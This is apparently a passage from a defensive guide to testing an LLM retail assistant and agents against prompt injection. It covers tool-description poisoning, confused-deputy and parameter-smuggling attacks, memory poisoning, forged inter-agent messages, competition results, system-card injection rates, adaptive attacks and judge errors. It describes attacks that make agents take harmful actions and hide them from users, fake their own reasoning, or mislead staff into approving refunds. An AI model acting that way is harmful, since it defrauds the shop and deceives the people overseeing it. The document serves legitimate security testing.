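The tracking tool's description goes into the prompt, so instructions hidden there can reach the model even when nobody has asked about a parcel. To test this, the tester adds a harmless instruction to the stand-in's description, such as "look up this test order", and then asks about kettles. The order service's log shows whether the lookup happened. Someone at the retailer should review every description before the application accepts it. Reviewers miss things, so the order and refund services still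 need their own checks.

A tool can also change after that review. The tester gets the stand-in approved, edits one sentence of its description, and sees whether the application asks for a new approval. The application can detect the edit by storing a fingerprint of the approved text and checking the current text against it. But a fingerprint won't help if the courier keeps the description and changes what the tool returns, because that code runs on the courier's server. The tester should try this too, by putting a harmless instruction in a tracking result. The application has to treat every result as outside text, however long the tool has worked safely. Ajayi warns that outside models and tools may change without any action by the client, so test results apply only to the versions and dates on record.

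MCP connections also need ordinary access tests. An access token should work only for its intended service (its audience) and permit only certain actions (its scope). The tester presents the courier tool's token to the order service, which should reject it. Ajayi's list also covers the server's identity, the user's consent and permission for each individual resource. A tracking tool that lets any logged-in customer look up any parcel number would fail the resource permission check.

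### Borrowed rights and smuggled values

The assistant's service account can open every order because the assistant serves every customer. In a confused deputy attack, someone who lacks those rights gets the assistant to use them. The tester logs in to one of two test accounts and asks the assistant for the other account's order. Even if the assistant declines, it may comply on another attempt, so the tester also sends the request straight to the order service, using the assistant's credentials and the first account's session. The service should refuse because that customer has no right to the order, even though the assistant's account can open it.

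With smuggled parameters, the assistant calls the right tool for the right customer, but one of the values comes from an attacker. The tester can put a false price of £45 in the delivery note for a £40 kettle and then request a refund that the rules allow. If the tool call contains £45, the amount came from the note. The tester also sends bad input directly to the refund service, such as a negative amount and an unexpected field. Strict validation should reject both. Removing parameters is even better. If the service accepts only an order number and looks up the price itself, nobody can smuggle in an amount.

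### Memory and messages between agents

Memory lets an attack outlast the conversation that delivered it. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes attackers planting false knowledge that affects an agent across sessions or affects other agents. On the staging site, the tester posts a review instructing the assistant to remember a harmless falsehood, such as that the customer always wants gift wrap. The tester asks the assistant about the kettle, ends the session, then starts another and orders something else. They then inspect the memory store, repeat the question from a second account, delete the entry and check that it stays deleted.

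The application should keep each customer's memories separate and record where each one came from. Lynch and Harang's rule is "once tainted, always untrusted", so a preference that came from a review shouldn't gain authority just because the assistant saved it. A memory also shouldn't be able to change a shop rule. The assistant can remember that a customer likes gift wrap, but the refund service should apply the thirty-day limit even if the assistant also remembers that the customer is exempt.

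Messages between agents can similarly hide an attack's origin. For example, a customer-facing assistant might read a planted review and tell the returns agent that a refund has been approved. The returns agent sees only a plausible request from another agent inside the company. To check for this, the tester sends the returns agent a message citing a nonexistent approval for a test order, first from the assistant's account and then from an account that shouldn't be able to contact it. The returns agent's system should reject the second message outright. For the first, it should look up the approval and check the original customer's rights, because passing a task to another agent shouldn't expand them.

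Two agents can also keep sending each other work indefinitely. Ajayi's tests cover limits on loops, retries and delegated tasks, as well as a stop control that lets a person halt the agents without relying on the model. The tester can start a long, harmless task, use the stop control, and check the logs for any tool calls made afterward.

### The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP (2025) published a separate risk list for agents in December 2025, with more than 100 contributors. The table takes its entry names from Giskard (2025), a company that sells AI testing tools. The examples and the matches with the 2026 LLM list are approximate and don't come from OWASP.

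| Agentic risk | Example from the extended assistant | Nearest LLM risk |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01: Agent Goal Hijack | A review turns a question about kettles into an order lookup | Prompt Injection |
| ASI02: Tool Misuse and Exploitation | A refund uses the false price in a delivery note | Excessive Agency |
| ASI03: Identity and Privilege Abuse | The assistant's account opens a stranger's order | Excessive Agency |
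| ASI04: Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The courier's tool changes after approval | Supply Chain |
| ASI05: Unexpected Code Execution | None, since the assistant can't run code | Improper Output Handling |
| ASI06: Memory & Context Poisoning | A false preference survives into the next session | Data and Model Poisoning |
| ASI07: Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | The returns agent accepts a forged approval | No close match |
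| ASI08: Cascading Failures | One false report of a faulty batch leads to hundreds of refunds | No close match |
| ASI09: Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Staff approve a refund because the assistant's summary sounds right | Misinformation |
| ASI10: Rogue Agents | The returns agent keeps acting outside its task | Excessive Agency, in part |

The LLM list applies to any application built on a language model, including a chatbot that can only talk. The agentic list covers what can happen once the model's output sets off a series of actions. Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, said in OWASP's announcement that it would remain a core resource with regular updates. The retailer needs both lists because the agentic list has no separate entry for a browser that loads a malicious image or a search that returns another customer's documents.

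The lists overlap most at Excessive Agency, which the agentic list splits between the tools an agent uses and the identity it uses them under. The split makes repairs easier to assign, since different developers may own the refund tool and the login system. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* includes misuse caused by an ambiguous prompt in its summary of ASI02, so an entry doesn't always imply an attacker. A report should therefore note whether the misuse depended on planted content.

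The list also introduces a principle called "least agency", which Aikido, a software security company, explains as granting an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This goes further than limiting permissions. For example, the retailer's assistant might have permission to refund a broken kettle but still have to wait for the customer to press a button before issuing the refund.

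### From AgentDojo to public competitions

Debenedetti and colleagues published AgentDojo, an early benchmark for prompt injection attacks on agents, in 2024. It gives an agent an ordinary task and puts an attacker's instruction in the data that a tool returns. It checks separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it followed the attacker's instruction, so an agent can't score well by doing nothing. According to a comparison by Dziemian and colleagues, AgentDojo covers tool calls but not coding agents or agents that operate a screen, and it doesn't require an attack to stay hidden from the user.

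Fixed sets of attacks go out of date quickly, but competitions produce new ones. The security company Gray Swan ran a large competition in March and April 2025, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated deployments, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. The paper reports a higher average, 12.7%, because it counts user sessions, which can contain several attempts. Planted text succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct messages in 5.7%. For forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. A test that uses only direct messages would probably miss the more effective kind of attack.

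Dziemian and colleagues report on the successor, in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to cause a harmful action and, in most scenarios, keep any sign of it out of the final reply. A program checked the tool calls, and a language model judged the reply. The attackers had unusual advantages, since they could read the conversation so far and knew which tool call they needed. But they had only one turn, so they couldn't adjust to the agent's answer. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real ones succeed. Some of the co-authors work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were tested, but the attackers didn't know which model they were attacking.

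The concealment rule makes the official rates understate how often attacks cause financial loss, since the retailer loses £40 whether or not the assistant mentions it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its official rate is 8.5% because only about 53% of those cases also passed the check on the reply. The same arithmetic suggests that Claude Opus 4.5, officially at 0.5%, took the harmful action about 2% of the time.

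Of 27 attack strategies, faking the model's own reasoning worked best, succeeding in 4.3% of 13,878 submissions. This is consistent with the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured. However, most of the models had their reasoning mode turned off, so the strategy may work differently on an agent that has it on. A template that presents the conversation as a simulation with a control panel worked, with only small changes, in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A second model that checks the first may add little protection if the same text can fool both.

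### What the system cards report

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests and risks. Anthropic published its *System `Card`* for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports the card's main injection results. VentureBeat covers the February card for Claude Opus 4.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives results from an August update to OpenAI's card, including results for attacks written by GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find them. For Google's models, the table uses results from the competition and from a replay in which Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on each model that could process images.

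| Model and setting | Attempts | Conditions | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, three kinds of agent | About 12,000 | Competition, with a check on the reply | 0.5% | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, three kinds of agent | About 19,600 | Same competition | 8.5% | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro | 2,679 each | Replay of attacks that had beaten at least one model | 45% and 16% | Dziemian and colleagues |
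| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | No extra safeguards | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 1 | Reasoning on, no extra safeguards | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Same | Up to 200 | Without and with safeguards | 78.6% and 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5, browser | 129 scenarios | Anthropic's own software | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's benchmark | Up to 15 | General injection test | 2.0% | The Decoder |
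| GPT-5.6 Sol, direct | Rate per attempt | Attacks by GPT-Red | About 0.05% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect | Rate per attempt | Average across OpenAI's indirect tests | 3.77% | TechRepublic |

The success rates in this table can't be used to rank the models, because OpenAI's 3.77% is a rate per attempt, Anthropic's 2.0% allows the attacker up to 15 tries, and the attacks and tasks were different. Comparisons within one test are safer. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Opus 5's predecessor, Opus 4.8, had a rate of 5.5%, so Anthropic has made progress. Results also depend heavily on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding environment but often failed when it operated a graphical interface. The retailer's assistant works in neither setting, so its tester can't rely on either result.

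A newer model isn't always more resistant to prompt injection. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that the card gave this little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. The analysis also notes comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

All of these models now have successors. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews a November card from Anthropic that again has a section on injection in agents. The retailer should check the card for the exact model it runs and find the test setting closest to its own. Even an excellent result there doesn't show what happens to the money when an attack succeeds.

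### The refund tool when the injection succeeds

SpecterOps suggests starting with four questions about any AI system: what identity it has, what it can read, what it can do, and what happens when someone abuses that access. For the refund tool, the retailer might answer with four controls:

- **Identity:** the refund service takes the customer from the login session and accepts only that customer's orders.
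- **Permission:** it pays only within thirty days of delivery, only the price paid, and only to the original card. It reads all three from the shop's records.
- **Approval:** a member of staff approves any refund above £50.
- **Spending limit:** no customer receives more than £100 a day.

Each column shows what one control would do by itself in the worst case, where the attacker can make the assistant request anything.

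| Request | Identity | Permission | Approval | Spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £40 for the customer's own four-month-old kettle | Allows | **Refuses** | Not needed | Allows |
| £90 for a £40 kettle that arrived last week | Allows | **Refuses** | Staff decide | Allows |
| £40 for last week's kettle, paid to a different card | Allows | **Refuses** | Not needed | Allows |
| £40 for a stranger's recent order | **Refuses** | Allows, but pays the stranger's card | Not needed | Allows |

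Of the four checks, only the permission check stops the forbidden refund in the first row. It also stops every request here that would pay the attacker. The identity check is still worth having because the stranger's refund costs the shop £40, even though the attacker doesn't receive the money.

The tester can verify this without any injections by sending the four requests directly to the refund service with the assistant's credentials. The service is ordinary code, so it should give the same answers every time. An attacker could still get around the check if another tool let the assistant correct a delivery date. They could change the date first and then get a refund that looks valid. The retailer's order lookup is read-only, which prevents this. The tester then does one full run through the assistant to confirm that the live application uses the service they checked.

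Approval is a weaker control than it looks because the agent can mislead the person approving. Lynch and Harang demonstrated attacks on Cursor, a coding tool that asks the user before it runs a command. One of their hidden instructions told the agent to find an excuse to get the command approved. The retailer's approval screen should therefore show the price and delivery date from the shop's records as well as the assistant's explanation. The tester has the assistant give a false reason for a refund and checks whether a staff member could tell from the screen that it is false. Lynch and Harang recommend asking for approval when untrusted text has influenced a sensitive action, so staff would not have to approve every large refund.

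The spending limit only caps a loss. If the permission check had a bug, 50 accounts could still take £5,000 a day, so the shop probably wants a limit on total refunds too.

None of the four controls detects a customer who falsely claims that last week's kettle arrived broken. This is ordinary refund fraud and doesn't require prompt injection. The shop could ask the customer to send a photograph or return the kettle.

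### Is agent security mostly an identity problem?

Russel Van Tuyl, who runs SpecterOps' consulting services, blames haste for the familiar failures the firm finds in AI systems. Companies connect a chatbot to everything to make it useful, without asking whether its tokens need so much access. In the Salesloft Drift incident, his example, attackers compromised one environment, stole the credentials behind a chatbot's connections, and used them to reach other systems. They didn't need an exploit specific to AI. Lynch and Harang observe that most "AI" vulnerabilities do damage only in combination with ordinary ones.

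The best reply is that injection changes who can exploit those failures. An over-privileged service account used to be dangerous mainly if someone stole its password or already worked inside the company. Once an agent uses that account and reads customer reviews, anyone who can post a review may be able to use the account without the password. Van Tuyl accepts much of this, calling prompt injection the biggest new element and comparing it to social engineering. The "Clinejection" case, which Van Tuyl also cites, combined an injection in untrusted content with a weakness in the software supply chain. Prompt injection is also unlikely to disappear. David C doubts there will ever be a complete fix, and so does OpenAI, according to Fortune (2025).

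Both positions call for tighter permissions first, because these help against both a stolen token and a planted review. The positions differ on attacks in which nobody exceeds their permissions. In the email scenario, the user is allowed to mark a message as read, and so is an assistant acting for that user, so even a perfect access system would allow it. Dziemian and colleagues deliberately chose harmful actions that resembled the agent's normal work, and the kettle review that leaks a customer's own order is a similar case.

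The identity argument is mostly right about the retailer's refunds, because the retailer can write its refund rules as code. It is much weaker for an email assistant, where the right action depends on what the user wanted, and no service behind the tool can look that up. Someone testing an email assistant therefore has to spend more time on whether the model resists planted text and on which actions should wait for the user's confirmation.

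## What does passing or failing such a test prove?

A language model normally chooses each token partly at random, so the same attack can fail once and succeed the next time. The retailer's tester therefore learns very little when the assistant refuses a forbidden refund, and much more when it grants one. A forbidden refund in the payment record proves that the attack is possible, however often it fails afterwards. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls this use of red teaming an "existence proof". Measuring how often an attack works takes far more care.

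### How many runs are enough?

If an attack succeeds in 5% of runs, a tester who tries it 20 times has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing it fail every time and reporting a pass.

If an attack fails in all n runs, the tester can still calculate an upper limit on its true success rate. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p gives that limit at 95% confidence, because an attack with a success rate above p would fail n times in a row less than 5% of the time.

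| Runs | Chance that a 5% attack succeeds at least once | Upper limit on the true rate if every run fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 45% |
| 20 | 64% | 14% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |
| 299 | Almost 100% | 1% |

Dividing three by the number of runs gives nearly the same limit for anything above about 20 runs.

The limit applies only to the exact text and configuration the tester used, and it assumes the runs are independent. The tester should therefore start a new session for each run, so saved memories don't carry over. The randomness setting should match the live shop's. With randomness turned off, all 299 runs may produce the same answer.

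Pooling the results of different attacks can hide a dangerous one, and an attacker needs only one that works. If a tester runs 49 attacks 20 times each and none of the 980 runs succeeds, the average success rate is probably below 0.3%. But that average is consistent with one attack working 14% of the time and the other 48 never working.

Running all 900 combinations from the taxonomy 299 times each would take 269,100 runs, so a sensible plan is to screen most attacks with a few runs and save the full 299 for those that could cost money. Requests sent directly to the refund service need hardly any repeats.

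### Attackers can try again

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, gives an early official measurement of repeated attempts. It comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, which uses "agent hijacking" to mean indirect injection against agents. CAISI staff tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. Across five malicious tasks, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on the first attempt. When the staff tried each attack 25 times, the figure rose to 80%.

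About a fifth of the attacks apparently failed all 25 times. If every attack had a 57% chance on each try, practically all of them would have succeeded at least once, so the 57% average mixed attacks that worked easily with others that hardly worked at all. The five tasks also ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately because a low success rate for the ransom task could matter more than a high one for the email.

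As with the system cards, percentages from different studies may be based on different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The first score counted the best of 392 replies to each request, while the second counted a single reply. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better.

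In the second part of CAISI's experiment, red teamers from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute devised new attacks specifically for the upgraded Sonnet. The strongest existing attack had succeeded against this model 11% of the time, which looked like good progress over the previous version. The red teamers developed the new attacks on one set of tasks and measured them on another, and the best succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three simulated settings they weren't designed for.

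Official testers have since measured public and tailored attacks separately, in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026). None of the 31 public attacks they tried ever hijacked GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, so a tester who stopped there would have reported a perfect score. They then used an automated system that kept revising its attacks. GLM-5.2 withstood more revisions than the other downloadable models in the test, but fewer than the closed American ones. This ranking is tentative because the second test covered only one malicious task and one delivery route.

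The choice of model does matter. According to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*, CAISI found in 2025 that the most secure of three DeepSeek models was 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, about the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, reports that attacks that beat robust models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was much less common. Testers who borrow attacks should therefore prefer those that have beaten a robust model.

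### Why a fixed catalogue understates the risk

Attackers can always rephrase the attacks on a fixed list, as Ben Naim points out. A filter's developer may also have used the list to build the filter, in which case a good score may reflect the filter's fit to the list more than its resistance to attack.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested this on 12 published defences. Several of the researchers were from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The defences used special wording in the prompt, extra training, separate filter models, or checks that rely on a secret the attacker doesn't know. Most of the original studies had reported attack success rates near zero.

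In each round of an attack, the attacker proposed some texts, scored the system's responses, and kept the most promising texts to revise. Depending on the defence, the researchers ran this loop with mathematical optimisation, with a model trained by trial and error, or with a model that rewrote earlier attempts. They also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Two that relied on prompt wording let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but over 95% of the adaptive ones. For a defence based on extra training, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant filter, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time. On a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

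These rates describe a determined attacker with few limits. The researchers set no tight budget, and the automated search could see the suspicion score each filter gave its text, which a customer of the retailer couldn't. A defence that fails by this standard can still do some good. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and checks whether it makes the same tool calls. Automated attacks tailored to its design beat it 95% of the time. But in one contest scenario using Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning on, it cut the success rate of human submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. That reduction is valuable if a failed attempt has consequences for the attacker, such as a blocked account.

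Other researchers have found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest fixed and adaptive attacks on each of several defences. On one small model, the average attack success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones, and on another the gap was 11.5 points. The gap depends on the attacker's skill, so buyers need to know more than that a defence was tested adaptively. Results also vary between fixed tests. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for comparing defences, found that defences that did well on one benchmark often failed on others.

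The most recent follow-up is *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind paper by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026). They report that frontier models largely resisted the fixed attacks by mid-2025, and that some recent models resist over 99% of the attacks carried over from the human contest. They then built a stronger attacker made up of 16 agents in eight teams. The agents share notes, see one another's best attempts, and together get up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios.

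Gemini 4 Argon's measured resistance depends heavily on which model powers the attacking swarm. With the older Gemini 3.8 Flash, Argon resisted at least 99% of the scenarios for the first 150 tries. When Argon itself powered the swarm, that fell to 87%, and to 66% after all 320 tries. Three open-weight models, including Kimi K3, resisted only 1% after all 320 tries. A result from an older attacker may therefore be too optimistic, even if the application hasn't changed.

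The scenarios may overstate the danger to a retailer. Kurakin and colleagues turned off Google's defences outside the model, and the attacker only had to trigger a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request, such as logging a pulse reading after a tutoring session. They did this to test whether a model follows planted text separately from whether it can recognise a dangerous action. A model that logs the reading might still refuse to issue a forbidden refund.

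Defences in ordinary code have so far done better than those that rely on the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine ways of protecting secrets against an adaptive attacker. Every one that relied on the model eventually leaked. A filter in the application's code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Developers have to specify what such a filter looks for, so the result doesn't apply to a planted falsehood or an improper refund. For code that restricts an agent's actions, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a test in which the attacker knows all the rules. In June 2026 it described the outcome of a strong test of this kind as unknown.

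### What known attacks are good for

Developers who use fixed lists can reply that known attacks are still the right regression test, a test that a team repeats after every change to check that old faults haven't returned. If an attack that failed on Monday works after the retailer updates its system prompt on Tuesday, the update is the likely cause. An adaptive attacker tries different texts each time, so a different result is harder to attribute to the update.

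Fixed tests are also easier to share. Kurakin and colleagues found that most researchers withhold their adaptive attackers for fear of misuse. The only open one they could run succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios, compared with 6 for their own attacker. Many real attackers also presumably copy attacks they find online. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters stop some unsophisticated attacks, and treat passing an automated evaluation as "necessary but not sufficient" for robustness.

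So the reply is right about what to run after each release, as long as the company doesn't treat a clean run as proof of security. The retailer could run its fixed set every week and pay for adaptive testing before launch, after changing the model, and whenever the assistant gets a new tool. It should also hide some attacks from its developers, who may otherwise adjust the filter until it passes the known list without learning how it handles other attacks.

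### Judges that misgrade

Researchers often use another model to judge whether an attack worked. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared such judges with human labels on 596 replies. A classifier built for the job caught 97% of the real successes, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was a false alarm. Three general chat models raised few false alarms but caught between 6% and 65% of the successes. The measured success rate for the same attacks can therefore vary widely depending on the judge.

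Errors matter most when real successes are rare. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the rate that a judge will report on average:

reported rate = (share of successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures flagged × (1 − true rate))

Suppose an attack succeeds 2% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of successes but also mistakes 5% of failures for successes. The reported success rate is 0.90 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.7%, and nearly three-quarters of the reported successes are failures. Judges may also make different mistakes on different models. In the researchers' example, two systems have the same true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other.

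When a method produces thousands of replies, an automated judge has many chances to make a mistake. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 replies that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, and rated 5,205 of them harmless. Four other judges did little better than chance at telling the harmful replies from the harmless ones. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. The sample leaves out the obvious refusals that a judge gets right, so it doesn't show that judges are useless overall. The results suggest that a person should read flagged replies before they go into a report.

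The retailer can often avoid the problem by checking the payment record. But programmed checks can also be wrong. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, AgentDojo's automatic check scored some attempts incorrectly, and human judges had to settle the appeals.

### Wrong version, missing control, imagined harm

Two models with similar names can behave very differently. Against the strongest swarm, Kurakin and colleagues found that Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted all 150 tries in 3% of scenarios, while Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in 31%. CAISI, which ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, also warns that versions hosted elsewhere may give different results, especially in security tests. The retailer's tester should therefore check that the staging copy uses the same model and hosting as the live shop.

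Chouldechova and colleagues show how much a missing negative control can matter. They sent an older model, Llama 2 7B, a set of supposedly harmful requests without any jailbreak and sampled 50 replies to each at a high randomness setting. The judge found at least one success for 83% of the requests, compared with 88% for the best jailbreak in the original study, which used a slightly different judge. Some of the requests were harmless, such as a question about using adult dating apps. For the retailer, the equivalent control is to ask plainly for the forbidden refund as many times as the tester tries the attack.

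Ajayi's warning against inferring damage from a model's words applies to research figures too. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its malicious code wouldn't have run. That is reasonable for studying whether models refuse, but it doesn't measure damage.

### How severe is it?

Security teams usually rate software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and EchoLeak's two different scores both use this scale. A score depends on factors such as whether the attacker needs an account and how badly the flaw affects confidentiality, integrity and availability.

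OWASP is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for agents. According to *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, an unofficial summary, AIVSS starts from CVSS 4.0, keeps the same scale, and adds factors that can raise the score, such as how independently the agent acts and which tools it can use. *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) also lists non-determinism and changing agent identities as factors. In March, Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The project expected to finish version 1.0 in 2026.

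According to the summary, CVSS treats a flaw as a fixed property of code, while AIVSS considers how a company uses the system. This slightly exaggerates the difference, because CVSS has optional metrics for a company's own environment. But a standard CVSS score doesn't account for whether a model can choose its next action, and that ability often makes an injection dangerous.

Adding points for an agent's autonomy shouldn't replace checking the surrounding code, such as the refund service's limits. OWASP describes the score as one input in deciding whether to keep using an agent, limit its features or withdraw it.

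A tester also shouldn't multiply severity by the success rate, because this can understate the risk from repeated attempts. If an attack works 15% of the time, a customer who can retry freely has about an 80% chance of success within ten tries. The rate matters more when attempts are expensive, difficult or likely to raise an alarm.

### A model finding

This invented finding uses the Crescendo attack on the refund function.

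| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | A customer can talk the assistant into refunding a four-month-old kettle |
| Codes | PIT-T-29, Crescendo, in Arcanum 1.6.1; AML.T0051.000 in MITRE ATLAS; AITG-APP-01 and AITG-APP-06 in OWASP's Testing Guide |
| Conditions | One ordinary customer account on the staging copy, 1 December 2026. The appendix gives the model version, system prompt and filter settings |
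| Runs | 40 new conversations of up to ten messages |
| Success rate | 6 of 40, or 15% (95% confidence interval: 6% to 30%) |
| Negative control | 40 conversations of the same length that asked plainly for the refund led to no payments |
| Verified effect | The payment provider's test system recorded six refunds of £40 |
| Not counted | In three more conversations, the assistant claimed to have issued a refund, but no payment followed |
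| Cause | The refund service doesn't check the delivery date. It also paid when the tester sent the request directly |
| Severity | High, because any customer can retry until the shop pays |
| Fix | The refund service refuses refunds more than thirty days after delivery |
| Status | Open |

A judge that read only the transcripts would have counted nine successes, or 22.5%. Luck is unlikely to explain the difference from the control group. If gradual escalation had no effect, all six payments would occur in the attack group in only about one in 78 such experiments.

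The retest depends on how the developers fix the fault. If they add the date check, the tester sends the refund service a few direct requests on either side of the thirty-day limit, then repeats the conversation to confirm that the assistant uses the repaired service. If they only reword the system prompt, the tester needs many more runs. If the old failure rate was 15%, 19 clean conversations would be convincing evidence of an improvement. But the old rate could have been as low as 6%, in which case the tester would need about 50. They would still test only the conversation the tester already knows.

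## How far have practitioners adopted these taxonomies and methods?

The sample finding on the refund function carries codes from Arcanum, MITRE and OWASP. The retailer's developers have probably heard of OWASP, may know MITRE, and would most likely have to look up Arcanum. Public evidence of adoption suggests the same order. Testing tools, consultancies and courses mostly name OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, often together with MITRE ATLAS. Arcanum's taxonomy has drawn attention from testers, and there is one clear case of outsiders adapting it. The step-by-step methods seem to have spread less than the attack categories, because security firms tend to write their own methods.

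Some signs of adoption are stronger evidence than others. Bookmarking a project is weak evidence because it takes little effort. Teaching a scheme takes more commitment, and a developer who builds one into a tool has to keep it up to date. Clients can hold a consultancy to a scheme it names in its published method. A contract or law that required a particular scheme would be stronger evidence still.

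### Stars, downloads and members

In January 2026, Arcanum's repository had 410 stars, which are GitHub users' bookmarks, according to SourcePulse. Users had added 63 of them in the previous 30 days, compared with an average of about 41 a month since the repository opened, so interest was growing. Nobody had submitted a change or reported a problem in those 30 days. For comparison, PurpleLlama, Meta's security toolkit for language models, had about 4,000 stars after two years.

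That comparison is a little unfair to Arcanum. PurpleLlama is software that people install, while Arcanum's repository was mainly something to read, and readers can use the interactive page without visiting GitHub. The star count is therefore a poor guide to how many testers consult the taxonomy.

Contributing to the taxonomy takes more effort than starring its repository. Haddix invited contributions in Executive Offense when he announced version 1.5 in January. The first technique from an outsider arrived in June, as one of the 65 additions in version 1.6.1, so Arcanum still does nearly all the work on the taxonomy.

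OWASP's figures are much larger. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), which publishes the Top 10, announced in September that people had downloaded the new edition more than 10,000 times in its first 48 hours and that the project had passed 30,000 LinkedIn members. Both figures come from the project's own press release, and neither measures how many people use the Top 10 for testing, since anyone can join the LinkedIn group and some downloads could have come from curious managers or people who already had a copy. The figures do show that OWASP can get a document to thousands of people within two days, which Arcanum probably can't.

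### Courses and certifications

Haddix teaches the Arcanum method at conferences and in the paid *Attacking AI* course, which spreads the taxonomy among working testers. Arcanum also maintains a directory of practice labs and security tools. Neither the teaching nor the directory is evidence of independent adoption, because both come from the firm behind the taxonomy.

What other trainers choose to teach is better evidence of adoption. The SANS Institute, a large security training company, offers a three-day course on attacking AI systems that prepares students for the GIAC AI Penetration Tester certification. Its syllabus, *SEC536* by Nethercott and Douglas, lists the OWASP Top 10 and MITRE ATLAS as frameworks to learn, alongside the EchoLeak case, but doesn't mention Arcanum.

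Even the OWASP and MITRE frameworks get little coverage in the course, sharing one topic in the first of three sections. The exam objectives have plain names such as "Direct Input Attacks" and "Infrastructure Attacks". Students spend most of their time on 15 practical labs, which cover subjects including poisoned memory, stored scripts in chat replies and attacks on MCP servers. The advertised benefits include learning to counter threats "beyond the OWASP top 10".

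The course also covers tool rug pulls and attacks that run up a victim's bill, which are both in Arcanum's taxonomy. A graduate could therefore know many of the same attacks as Haddix's students without knowing any of Arcanum's codes. The graduate's reports would most likely use the framework names from the course.

### Labels inside testing tools

Developers can label a tool's tests with a framework's categories, so that users can select tests and group results by category. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes a free tool with more than 190 probes, each of which sends prompts designed to make a model fail. Version 0.18.0 labels its probes with the OWASP Top 10, the software weakness catalogue CWE, the AI vulnerability database AVID, the EU AI Act and a set of red-teaming techniques from academic research, but not with MITRE ATLAS or Arcanum.

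The retailer's tester could use these labels to run every garak probe for prompt injection with one command. By default, garak collects only five replies to each prompt, so a clean result under an OWASP heading shows only that the application passed a limited test for that risk.

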